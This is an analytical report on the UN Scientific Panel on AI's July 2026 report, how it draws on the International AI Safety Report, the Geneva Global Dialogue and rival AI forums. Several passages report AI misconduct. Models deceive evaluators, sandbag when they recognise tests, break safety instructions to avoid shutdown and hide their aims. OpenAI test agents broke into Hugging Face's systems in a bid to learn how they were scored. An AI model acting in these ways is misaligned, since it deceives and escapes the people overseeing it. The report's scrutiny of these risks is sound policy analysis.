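On 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva, the Panel published a preliminary report with 386 numbered references. Three are to the International AI Safety Report, which the Panel cites eight times. None is to the G7's Hiroshima code, to the declarations and commitments from the AI summits, or to a system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. No reference names a safety institute as its author. On the five-level scale, the Safety Report and the safety policies of three companies reached level 1, citation as evidence, but the other club outputs did not.

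### Six weeks of writing

The members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Ressa told reporters at the launch that they wrote the text in about a month and a half, using figures up to May, according to a United Nations transcript produced by speech recognition. The Safety Report's roughly 100 experts took far longer, publishing their first full edition fourteen months after the Bletchley summit.

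The Panel had 40 members and a small staff. Three editors from the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the Panel on substance. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as the ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described the July report as groundwork for a first comprehensive report in 2027.

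Ressa said that a group this varied doesn't drift towards the most alarming claim. She said the more members contested a finding, the more evidence and negotiation it needed, so the text was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also called it the minimum on which all of them agreed, although in the printed disclaimer members claim only a broad consensus. Nationals of 37 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, put their names to a report warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Twenty-eight governments had accepted a similar warning at Bletchley. The Panel's members don't speak for their governments, but even their broad consensus means that a diplomat can no longer dismiss the idea as one held only by the summits' invitees.

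The findings cover seven domains, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI:

- AI science and where it is heading;
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, individual flourishing and child safety;
- governance and reliability.

### What the Panel reports about frontier AI

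The Panel's main evidence on the speed of AI progress is METR's measure of the longest software tasks AI systems can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. That length doubled about every 6.6 months until October 2024 and has doubled about every 4.6 months since, which the Panel summarises as "four to seven months". If the trend holds, AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) will soon complete work that takes programmers days or weeks. The Panel also cites scores from standard tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, the best result rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.

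Testing has not kept up, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives six reasons. Developers design most safety tests of their own models and decide what data to share with governments. Models may have memorised test answers that were already public during training. Many tests have become too easy to distinguish between very capable models. Models sometimes deceive their evaluators. Some can also recognise a test, so a model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, either on instruction or on its own. Finally, agents are harder to test than chatbots because they use tools over long tasks and interact with other agents.

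The Panel describes three responses. Evaluators can replace fixed questions with tasks in working software environments, though these cost more to build. Researchers can study a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty, but outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access. Companies and governments can use incident reports and anonymised usage data to track what happens after release.

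The Panel writes that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Current oversight methods don't reliably detect models that hide their abilities or aims. Adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically solve the problem, and the Panel suggests assigning people to tasks that involve high uncertainty, ethical judgment or results that machines can't yet verify.

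Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves. The Panel suggests that they could build it through national and regional safety institutes and temporary technical postings for regulators. It therefore treats the existing institutes as a model for other countries, though it names none of them as the author of a source.

### Eight citations of the Safety Report

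The Panel lists the Safety Report three times. Two of the entries are for the 2026 edition, and the third is for an update from October 2025.

| Place in the Panel's report | What the citation supports | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | New training techniques and extra computing power at the moment of answering are raising capabilities | 2026 edition |
| Start of the chapter on evidence | AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, earlier than many experts had predicted | 2026 edition |
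| 2.1, on measurement | Without independent testing, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill | 2026 edition |
| 3.4, on security | Alignment concerns arise where AI behaviour departs from human goals and values | 2026 edition |
| 3.4, box on cyber capabilities | Advanced models might help private actors spread biological or other threats | 2025 update |
| 3.7, on governance | Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" | 2026 edition |
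| 3.7, on governance | Governance instruments are fragmented, concentrated in companies and insufficient | 2026 edition |
| 3.7, box on open-source AI | People can misuse openly released models, for example to write malware | 2026 edition |

Eight citations in a text with 386 references is a small share, but the "evidence dilemma" is more important to the report than a single citation suggests. This is the choice between acting on AI before the evidence is clear and waiting until it may be too late. The Panel uses it to frame the executive summary, and the press release presents it as the report's central challenge for governments. The shared idea is unsurprising given Bengio's role in both reports.

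The Panel uses two of its other citations of the Safety Report to criticise arrangements that the clubs rely on, arguing that outsiders have to trust developers' goodwill and that existing governance instruments are insufficient. Both points apply to the Seoul commitments, under which each company sets and enforces its own thresholds. A UN body can therefore use a club's science and still take a less favourable view of the club's promises.

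### Company papers and absent institutes

The Panel's four references to the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all support a single sentence on how developers restrict models above their own risk thresholds. The Panel doesn't mention that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had promised at Seoul to publish such frameworks, or that other companies signed the same commitment and published nothing. Readers therefore learn about the practice but not about the public commitment they could measure it against.

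The Panel relies more heavily on two Anthropic publications about the company's Mythos model, which support four passages. Much of the box on cyber capabilities rests on one of them and on an article by Mozilla, which used the model to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. According to the Panel, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Monthly security fixes in Firefox rose from 20–30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Mozilla's figures have some independent value because its engineers had to confirm and repair the flaws, whereas Anthropic was reporting on its own product. A safety institute's test would have been better evidence for a passage about whether outsiders can verify companies' claims.

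| Club output, or document linked to one | Entries in the reference list | How the Panel uses it |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | 3, for two documents | Eight citations |
| Companies' safety frameworks | 4 | One sentence on risk thresholds |
| System cards | None | Anthropic's other Mythos publications support four passages |
| Safety institutes' reports | None under an institute's name | Names the institutes' network once, as a forum |
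| Hiroshima code and company reports under it | None | No mention |
| Summit declarations and commitments | None | Names the summits once, as forums |

The count of institute reports may be slightly too low, since institute staff also publish papers under their own names. The absence of the Hiroshima process is clearer. The reference list includes seven publications by the OECD, which runs the G7's reporting scheme, on subjects such as competition, disinformation and schooling, but none concerns the scheme. Panel members evidently did not object to the OECD as a source. They may have found companies' unverified descriptions of themselves too weak to use, or not had time to read them.

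The Panel's measures of capability came mostly from METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Neither belongs to a club of governments, so the Panel could describe frontier AI capabilities without the safety institutes, though neither they nor the Panel can make a company hand over a model.

### References that don't support the text

Some of the report's references poorly match the claims they accompany. The Panel writes that standard measures of AI capacity overlook human skills and supporting institutions, and cites the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, presumably because of a numbering error. It cites a dataset of stereotypes about nationalities and regions for its claim that developing countries are disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse. It also writes that "AI developers" reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code, but the source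 is a blog post by Google's chief executive about Google.

The gaps in referencing are more serious where the Panel discusses the gravest risks. Its main paragraph on losing control of AI agents has no references. The Panel later writes that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, but it cites a paper from 2015, years before today's AI agents existed. Under its list of evidence gaps, it writes that "studies show" AI is lowering the expertise needed for bioengineered agents, but names none.

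These sourcing problems don't make the claims wrong. The Panel cites other, more recent papers on deception and on models that recognise tests, and six weeks is very little time to check several hundred references. But a government that dislikes a finding will start with the footnotes, and these would be easy to challenge. The Panel's sourcing was thinnest on biological risk and loss of control, and there it also drew least on club-made science, although the Safety Report has whole sections on both topics, with the research behind them.

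### Compared with the Safety Report of February 2026

The 2026 edition of the Safety Report focuses on emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose models. It covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. It then covers methods for managing risk. The Panel had to fit those subjects and many others into fewer than 50 pages of text.

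| Subject | Safety Report, February 2026 | Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Own section | A detailed box with newer figures, and shorter passages |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own section | One sentence in the same box, and one item under evidence gaps |
| Loss of control | Own section | One paragraph, and shorter passages |
| Evaluation | Treated with methods for managing risk | First of eight main findings |
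| Technical safeguards | Own section | A few sentences |
| Jobs | Own section | Most of one domain, including growth forecasts |
| Children, languages, human rights, environment, education, farming | No sections of their own | Most of three domains and part of a fourth |

The two reports are closest on evaluation. Both describe models that behave differently when tested, benchmarks that overstate or understate real ability, and developers who know far more than regulators. The Panel puts more emphasis on the consequences for countries with no testing capacity, while the Safety Report gives more detail on what developers and evaluators can do about these problems.

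On cyberattacks, the Panel could consider more recent developments than the Safety Report, which came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Both reports describe the ability to find software flaws as dual-use. The Panel adds that developers had limited the strongest models to a select group of organisations. A hospital in a country outside that group would face attackers with improving tools and might have to wait for the matching defences.

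The two reports differ most on loss of control. In February the Safety Report defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to bring this about. In July the Panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as agents gain autonomy, but did not define loss of control or estimate how close current systems were to causing it.

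The Panel mostly adds evidence about people whom frontier testing tends to miss. It cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also reports that AI systems work well in only a few of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. In Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

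Such errors also matter for the clubs' work, because a developer that tests a model's safeguards only in English may learn little about how the model behaves in a clinic in Asmara. The safety institutes could extend their methods to more languages, and the Panel's evidence gives governments outside the network a reason to ask for that. This evidence is probably the report's most useful addition to club-made science, although it appears far from the passages on frontier models.

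### Forty kinds of governance instrument

The Panel counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI. It finds them fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and rarely measured for real-world effect. Some have no way to measure results, and others measure only inputs, such as money spent or courses held. The Panel warns that governance may become symbolic without better measurement.

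This finding bears most directly on the clubs' commitments. The OECD can count the companies that file reports under the Hiroshima process, and METR can count those that publish safety frameworks. Researchers can't tell from either count whether a company tested a model more carefully, delayed a release or prevented an accident. To find out, they would have to compare companies' conduct before and after signing, or compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, and much of this would require internal records.

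The Panel doesn't publish its inventory, so readers can't tell whether the finding covers a particular instrument, such as the Hiroshima code or the Seoul commitments, or how the Panel judged it. "Rarely measured" also doesn't mean "ineffective", since a reporting scheme may have changed companies' behaviour without anyone having studied it. The Panel observes this distinction in its list of evidence gaps, where it calls the evidence of effectiveness thin, but it goes further when it says that current instruments are "insufficient".

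### Why the Co-Chairs made no recommendations

At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations weren't the Panel's role. He said they would politicise its work and "pollute" its ability to provide scientific evidence. Ressa argued that leaving them out makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

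Their argument is stronger than an appeal to the non-prescriptive rule alone. Governments that disagree about regulation can still accept the same account of what models do. If the Panel had proposed an inspection body, the United States, which had already voted against the Panel's membership, could have treated the evidence as part of a campaign for that body. The drawback is that the Panel documents a lack of outside verification but leaves others to decide what to do about it.

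Ressa said the prescribing would happen at the Dialogue in Geneva the following week. That overstated what the Dialogue could do, since its yearly meeting ends with a summary by its Co-Chairs and states don't have to agree on a text until 2027. For at least ten months, neither the Panel nor the Dialogue would turn the findings into advice that governments had accepted.

Although the Panel's own position is not to make recommendations, it effectively makes two. In a passage on chatbots and younger users, it writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". It also says the most urgent shift required is from moderating content to regulating the design of persuasive systems. Its wording is more restrained on risk thresholds for frontier models, where companies had made explicit promises that the Panel could have compared with their conduct.

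### Whether a broad remit dilutes frontier risk

Guterres had told the members at their first meeting that their mandate was deliberately broad, ranging from frontier systems to AI's effects on societies. The reference list gives a rough idea of how much that breadth limited coverage of frontier AI. The domain on culture, autonomy and child safety introduces 59 sources not cited earlier in the report. The domain on security introduces 12, eight of which concern environmental or social effects such as water use and electronic waste. The earlier findings on measurement and on agents add another 29, so frontier AI is better covered than the security domain alone suggests. Still, no part of the report examines biological misuse or loss of control in any depth.

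The report did give frontier risk prominence, however. The Panel's central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with capabilities, and Bengio said in the press release that science can't currently rule out catastrophic harm. Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the report overemphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) saw a different bias, arguing that the Panel warns about the power of a few companies while promoting a rapid spread of AI that would depend on those companies' investment and infrastructure. In his view, deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is political, so a "non-political" mandate can't settle the question.

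McNeil is right that choosing subjects involves political judgment. This is also true of the Safety Report, whose focus on severe risks reflects the priorities of the summit that commissioned it. His charge that the Panel promotes rapid adoption is less convincing, because the Panel says repeatedly that access alone brings limited benefits or even harm. It points to open models and shared public infrastructure as ways to reduce dependence, though it also says countries need to attract private investment.

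The report's breadth helps frontier safety. An education or health minister has little reason to open a report on dangerous capabilities, but may well read one that covers children's use of chatbots or AI in clinics, and will find the problems of testing in the same document. Guterres said the report was going to every government, and the UN published the executive summary in all six of its official languages. The General Assembly had also held an informal briefing on the Panel on 19 June, chaired by its president, Annalena Baerbock, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). The Safety Report has no comparable access to governments beyond those that nominate its advisers.

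The Panel's broad remit therefore seems to have reduced how deeply the report covers frontier risk more than how much attention it gives the subject. That is reasonable for an annual report, provided the Panel covers the subject in more depth elsewhere.

### The first thematic brief

On 21 September, the Panel released *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on a subject it hadn't listed among its planned briefs (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Ten weeks earlier, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them.

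According to Bengio, a real system combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel's more immediate explanation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better passwords and network barriers would help with the cybersecurity problem but might not stop an agent that understands them and plans around them.

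The brief also defines loss of control, which the July report did not, as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This is broader than the Safety Report's definition, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control. OpenAI contained its agents, so the incident doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition, but it arguably met the Panel's for as long as the attack lasted. Governments comparing the two reports may think the scientists disagree about the facts unless they notice that the definitions differ.

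The Panel separates what happened at Hugging Face from what more capable agents might do later. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. It looks to practices already used in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. Qinghua Lu, the member whose background is closest to the safety institutes' work, said these practices may not be enough and called for new ones that cover both the AI and the system around it. That was closer to advice than anything the Co-Chairs said in July.

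The Panel thinks AI safety may now be a question of "collective security" rather than one for companies alone, because a local failure could spread across borders. At the UN, that phrase usually refers to joint action by states against threats to peace. Governments that want to keep the Panel and the Dialogue out of military questions may object to the term, even though the incident began in a company's civilian test.

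The brief came out as an advance unedited version while world leaders gathered in New York, which lends some support to the concern Oweke raised for the Council on Foreign Relations that briefs receive lighter scrutiny. But the Safety Report's February edition was by then seven months old and could not have covered the attack. Governments now had a UN source of evidence on a fast-moving frontier AI incident that was more recent than the clubs' main scientific report.

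## The first Dialogue in Geneva and its summary, July to September 2026

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the first Dialogue and had to fit the resolution's seven themes into two days. They grouped the themes into four clusters: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. They put interoperability in the same cluster as safety, so one three-hour session had to cover both AI safety and how to make different countries' rules work together.

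### Six months of consultations

The consultations started in January 2026, according to the South African news site IT-Online, and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent the largest share, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an article from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics. The Co-Chairs also asked which existing initiatives the Dialogue should build on and what it could add to them. This gave supporters of the Hiroshima code or the safety institutes a chance to argue that the Dialogue should build on them, which the resolution hadn't given them.

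Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. This split matters because governments will agree on the text due in 2027 without the other groups.

The ranking doesn't show that governments oppose work on frontier safety. A ministry that can't afford computing power or hire engineers will naturally put those needs first, and it may still want rules for the models it buys. Ranking safety first doesn't amount to a call for risk thresholds either. Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights group WITNESS, told the safety session that people tend to think of catastrophic risk when they hear the word "safe". In his view, the most widespread harm is already here,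 because the public can no longer tell which images are real (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*, machine transcript). A group like his could rank safety first and give frontier models little attention.

A proposal on frontier AI would probably do best if it served both capacity-building and safety, for example by training regulators to test models.

### The opening in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. CADE puts attendance at 163 countries, with over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. By that count, at least 30 of the UN's 193 members did not attend. Speakers at the meeting gave higher figures of 170 countries and nearly 4,000 people. Even by CADE's count, almost six times as many countries were represented as at the Bletchley summit.

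Guterres named safety first among his four priorities, ahead of human rights, capacity and transparency. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. The Seoul commitments and the safety institutes already deal with these subjects, but he mentioned neither, and he didn't suggest who should write the baselines.

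He was more specific about children, proposing an AI Child Safety Pledge. Its first rule is that no company should deploy a system that children can reach without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight. Several leading frontier developers offer chatbots that children can use, so the pledge would apply to many of the companies that signed at Seoul. It would ask them to accept outside scrutiny, though only for harm to children, whereas at Seoul they kept the right to judge for themselves whether a model had crossed a threshold.

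Bengio and Ressa presented the Panel's report in plenary on the first day, again without recommendations. Delegates used it readily. The European Union's representative described the preliminary findings as a contribution to the Dialogue. The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that connects national mail services, cited the finding that AI agents might not follow instructions. It concluded that a person must remain accountable when an automated system holds or clears a parcel.

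### Who spoke for the clubs' work

The organisers of the safety session asked about existing work. Virginia Dignum, who moderated the first discussion and published her criticism of the Panel's independence the next day, asked which existing laws, standards and initiatives could serve as a common foundation.

Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, named the OECD's AI principles and the G7's Hiroshima code. He said Japanese officials were comparing the Hiroshima framework with the one that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has for advanced AI models. They had found far more similarities than gaps, and many of the gaps came from social or cultural differences. He suggested that other governments could do the same with their own frameworks, which would require officials with enough time to read both documents closely but no UN text.

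Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys explained why such comparisons can mislead. Infosys had tried to use AI to match requirements across rulebooks and found it much harder than expected. In standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), he said, transparency means that a model's output can be explained. Under the EU's AI Act, it means that a company can provide evidence such as system logs. So even if two governments agree on a principle, a company that follows one set of rules may still break the other.

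In a separate statement, Japan told the session that about 70 countries and regions had joined the Friends Group, whose members endorse the Hiroshima principles. The Hiroshima process therefore has support far beyond the G7, but from well under half of UN members. Japan offered the process to the Dialogue as "one of the existing best practices".

France said 56 companies had signed up to the Hiroshima principles. It also wanted UN organisations to help draw up common safety and security standards, and governments to work together on independent evaluation of models before release. South Africa, which isn't in the G7, credited the Hiroshima principles, the OECD's principles and the EU's AI Act with helping establish a shared baseline. It added that AI had since changed a great deal and that governance remained fragmented.

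The UK minister, Seema Malhotra, spoke about the network of safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report, both of which her government helps to run. She presented the Safety Report as a companion to the Panel's report. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, went further. She wanted the Dialogue to be the "connective tissue" between the Panel's work, other safety reports and the institutes' network.

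Qinghua Lu, the Panel member from Australia's national science agency, came closest to proposing a rule on thresholds. She suggested that countries agree on common principles for managing risk, including evaluation by independent third parties and a ban on deploying any system whose risk exceeds a threshold set by government. Companies set the threshold under the Seoul commitments, so her suggestion would move the most important decision to the state. She made it as one of many contributors to a discussion, and the non-prescriptive rule would have prevented the Panel from including it in its report.

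Lu also praised the safety institutes' joint test of language models. The participating countries used a common method to test different languages, then compared results. She said this produced richer evidence than any one country could gather alone.

Pakistan objected to the way such institutes and their frameworks shape the field. Its delegate argued that a small number of states and firms set the benchmarks for trustworthy AI while most of the world has no voice, and that this would produce standards that are "exported rather than shared". Pakistan wanted inclusive UN processes to develop safety norms. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, gave technical support for this concern. Her research on algorithm audits had found supposedly gold-standard test sets in which often less than 5 per cent of the data represented the majority of the world's people.

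Pakistan's objection applies more strongly to a finished standard than to a shared method. If Pakistani laboratories can adapt a test to Urdu and publish their findings, they gain some influence over how evaluators judge models. But that doesn't give them a say in which risks to test for, and the institutes' network has only ten members.

| Club output | Who raised it in the safety session | What they wanted |
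|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima principles and code | Japan, France, South Africa, WITNESS | Japan: comparison with other frameworks; France: common practices; WITNESS: a place in the Co-Chairs' summary |
| International AI Safety Report | UK, Finlay | Use alongside the Panel's report |
| Safety institutes' network and joint tests | UK, Finlay, Lu | Shared methods and a link with the Panel |

None of these speakers named the Seoul commitments or asked the General Assembly to endorse anything a smaller group had produced. Gregory of WITNESS made the most direct request, urging the Co-Chairs to record in their summary that interoperability should rest on existing human rights conventions, the Hiroshima process and laws such as the EU's AI Act. Japan, France and the UK promoted their own work without asking other states to adopt it. This was probably sensible, because a request for endorsement could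 have provoked a dispute over who wrote the texts, but it left the Co-Chairs with no proposal from these three countries to record.

Costa Rica, which co-chaired the session, proposed a possible compromise: before the 2027 Dialogue, countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and multilingual test methods. They could then recognize one another's tests and audits. Much of this would draw on the kind of work the safety institutes already do, without asking states to accept the institutes' authority.

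### The "Dialogue of Dialogues"

Two sessions on the second afternoon covered other AI forums. The first dealt with existing governance initiatives and how they complement one another. One panellist drew a lesson from internet governance, where important work had developed outside the UN, and the UN had let it grow and found ways to work with it. On that model, the G7 could keep its code, the safety institutes could keep their tests, and the Dialogue would be a place to compare them.

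At the same session, UN officials launched a new version of an online catalogue of the UN's AI work. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the afternoon, UNESCO counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN entities, but only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one entity. The UN was offering to coordinate a crowded field while its own organisations still mostly worked separately.

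The "Dialogue of Dialogues" took up the 90 minutes before the closing ceremony. The UN technology envoy had earlier used the same phrase to describe the whole meeting. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, introduced the segment, and Iceland's president, Halla Tómasdóttir, gave the first speech. The Co-Chairs asked participants to identify messages from the two days and to explore how different initiatives could "inform and reinforce one another".

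The programme's description of the segment did not name the G7, the OECD or any other forum. It referred to a moderated exchange about the thematic discussions, so the "dialogues" in the segment's title were partly the Dialogue's own sessions. States had no text to approve, so praise for the Hiroshima process, however strong, could only have brought the process to level 2 on the five-level scale (discussion at the Dialogue), unless the Co-Chairs then included it in their summary.

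Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) treats the "Dialogue of Dialogues" as a proposed way of cooperating that could continue after Geneva. The London think tank concedes that this approach can't counter the technological dominance of the United States and China, but argues that countries could strengthen their collective position by linking existing initiatives and improving technical interoperability. This would require regular contact between the people who run the initiatives, which a 90-minute plenary can only start.

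### What governments said

The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, rather than a minister. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, and said that voluntary cooperation between companies and governments is the only approach to AI security that is agile enough. Her reason was that companies understand where AI is heading and governments do not. She gave the UN no role in this cooperation. Her position matched a June 2026 executive order, under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release.

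Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, said frontier AI had capabilities that were unimaginable even a few weeks earlier. He presented the EU's risk-based law as experience it could share and stressed the need for evidence from the Panel. Germany announced plans for its own institute to evaluate advanced AI and connect it to international networks. The UK saw the UN's jobs as building a common evidence base, maintaining principles for trustworthy AI, and helping countries get support and expertise, and did not include writing new rules among them.

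China joined a statement that Senegal delivered for a new network of AI training and research centres, whose participants also include Germany, India, Japan and Kenya. The network asked governments and companies for money, expertise and partnerships. This was consistent with China's request in February that the Panel treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The statement shows that China and several G7 members can endorse the same AI text when it concerns capacity-building.

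Indonesia's phrase "capacity before compliance" summed up what many developing countries wanted. Malawi's minister said his country lacks reliable energy, affordable data and investment, yet others expect it to meet the same high standards as rich countries. As a result, he said, it must either take unacceptable risks or fall behind. Pakistan called for a voice in writing the rules and for shared computing power. Zimbabwe wanted a global fund and a framework for recognising other countries' AI ethics standards.

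Some governments wanted more than help with capacity. Bahrain is leading early work on a study for a global AI treaty to address risks. Thailand offered itself as a place to test governance rules. India described the Dialogue as "a deciding forum", although the resolution gives the annual meeting no decisions to make.

These statements leave room for a deal. Governments with testing institutes want others to use common methods, and governments without them want training, equipment and a say. But to evaluate the most advanced models, a country needs access to them as well as knowledge of the methods, and Strickland's statement shows that Washington wants access to remain a voluntary matter between companies and governments.

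### The Co-Chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their summary on 8 September. It has 18 pages, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an article by Joris de Mooij. The Co-Chairs observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reproduces:

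- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills continue to shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
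- Governing AI is beyond any one government or company and takes cooperation, for which the UN is a "distinctive convening platform".

The four areas of convergence don't mention any club output, risk threshold or testing practice, and don't include the words "frontier" or "safety". Three of the four clusters on the agenda (opportunities, divides and human rights) each have a matching area. The fourth cluster covered safe AI and interoperability, but only interoperability appears in the areas of convergence, in a call for "inclusive and interoperable approaches".

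This is a large omission, given that Guterres put the subject first and most non-government groups ranked it highest. The summary may still reflect governments' positions accurately. Pakistan and the UK had very different views of the safety institutes' role in setting norms, and the United States and France differed on how far governments should rely on voluntary cooperation. The Co-Chairs were looking for areas of agreement, and delegations agreed much more about children and computing power.

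The most useful wording for the clubs is in the fourth area, where the Co-Chairs call for cooperation to "promote greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives". In 2025, negotiators had dropped similar references from the early drafts of the resolution. The Co-Chairs' phrase is broad enough to include the Hiroshima code, the institutes' tests, UNESCO's ethics recommendation and China's initiatives. However, it does not specify which initiatives matter most, who would judge their coherence, or what should happen when two of them conflict.

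The Co-Chairs were also cautious about the UN's own position, calling it a "convening platform". This is a much smaller role than the "main channel" for AI governance that China had called for in September 2025, and closer to the EU's description of the UN as "an appropriate forum". Supporters of the G7 or the safety institutes can accept this wording because it doesn't place their work under UN authority.

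On the five-level scale, the Hiroshima process, the Safety Report and the institutes' network reached level 2 in Geneva, because participants discussed them. Level 3 requires a record in the summary, and none of them appears in its four areas of convergence. A mention elsewhere in the 18-page summary would count as level 3, but it would show only that the Co-Chairs thought a point worth recording, not that delegations were moving towards agreement on it. Next year's Co-Chairs have to take the whole summary into account, but they will find it easier to build on a stated convergence than on a reported remark.

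Child protection may be the best way to bring practices that began with frontier safety into the UN Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation singles it out among the summary's recurring themes. If states agreed that companies must test chatbots for harm to children and let outsiders check the results, they would have accepted two principles that also apply to testing for hacking or biological weapons risks. They would still have to agree on those risks separately.

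### What other groups did that summer

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, three weeks before the Dialogue. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI joined them for discussions. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on a safer digital space for minors that contained commitments on age-appropriate AI and AI-generated abuse images. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, even though the simpler version of its reporting framework had come out only in May.

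This weakens the case for naming the process in a UN text, since a sceptical diplomat can ask why all member states should recognise something that the G7's own leaders left out. Japan and France could answer that ministers and the OECD run the process and that leaders' texts can't cover everything. Both governments defended the process in Geneva, but an endorsement from the leaders would have strengthened their argument.

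On 25 and 26 June, the United States hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. There, it and 34 other states signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours a pro-growth approach to AI. The US government had told the UN that states did not need to agree on common understandings about AI governance, but it was evidently willing to agree on a text when it could choose the partners and the subject.

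China took a more institutional approach by setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it around the time of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, from 17 to 20 July. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. As a permanent organisation, it could work on AI all year, while the Dialogue lasts two days. At the conference, China's planning agency also released an action plan for AI cooperation that includes security governance.

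At the AI for Good summit in Geneva, which overlapped with the Dialogue, a Chinese research academy called on organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. China doesn't belong to the safety institutes' network, so this could lead to two sets of test methods, each used by different countries. China and the network could also compare their methods, which is the kind of technical task the "Dialogue of Dialogues" was meant to encourage.

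The ITU had its own group of leaders, the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. At its first meeting, on 8 July, the commission made the 2.2 billion people still offline its priority.

| Group or meeting | Date in 2026 | Who took part or signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Évian | 15–17 June | Seven governments and the EU, with invited countries and companies | Nine declarations, none naming the Hiroshima process |
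| Pax Silica summit, Washington | 25–26 June | 35 states signed the AI statement | Support for a pro-growth approach to AI |
| UN Dialogue, Geneva | 6–7 July | 163 countries, with companies and civil society | Co-Chairs' summary, not negotiated by states |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July | 29 countries signed the founding agreement | A new organisation, probably based in Shanghai |

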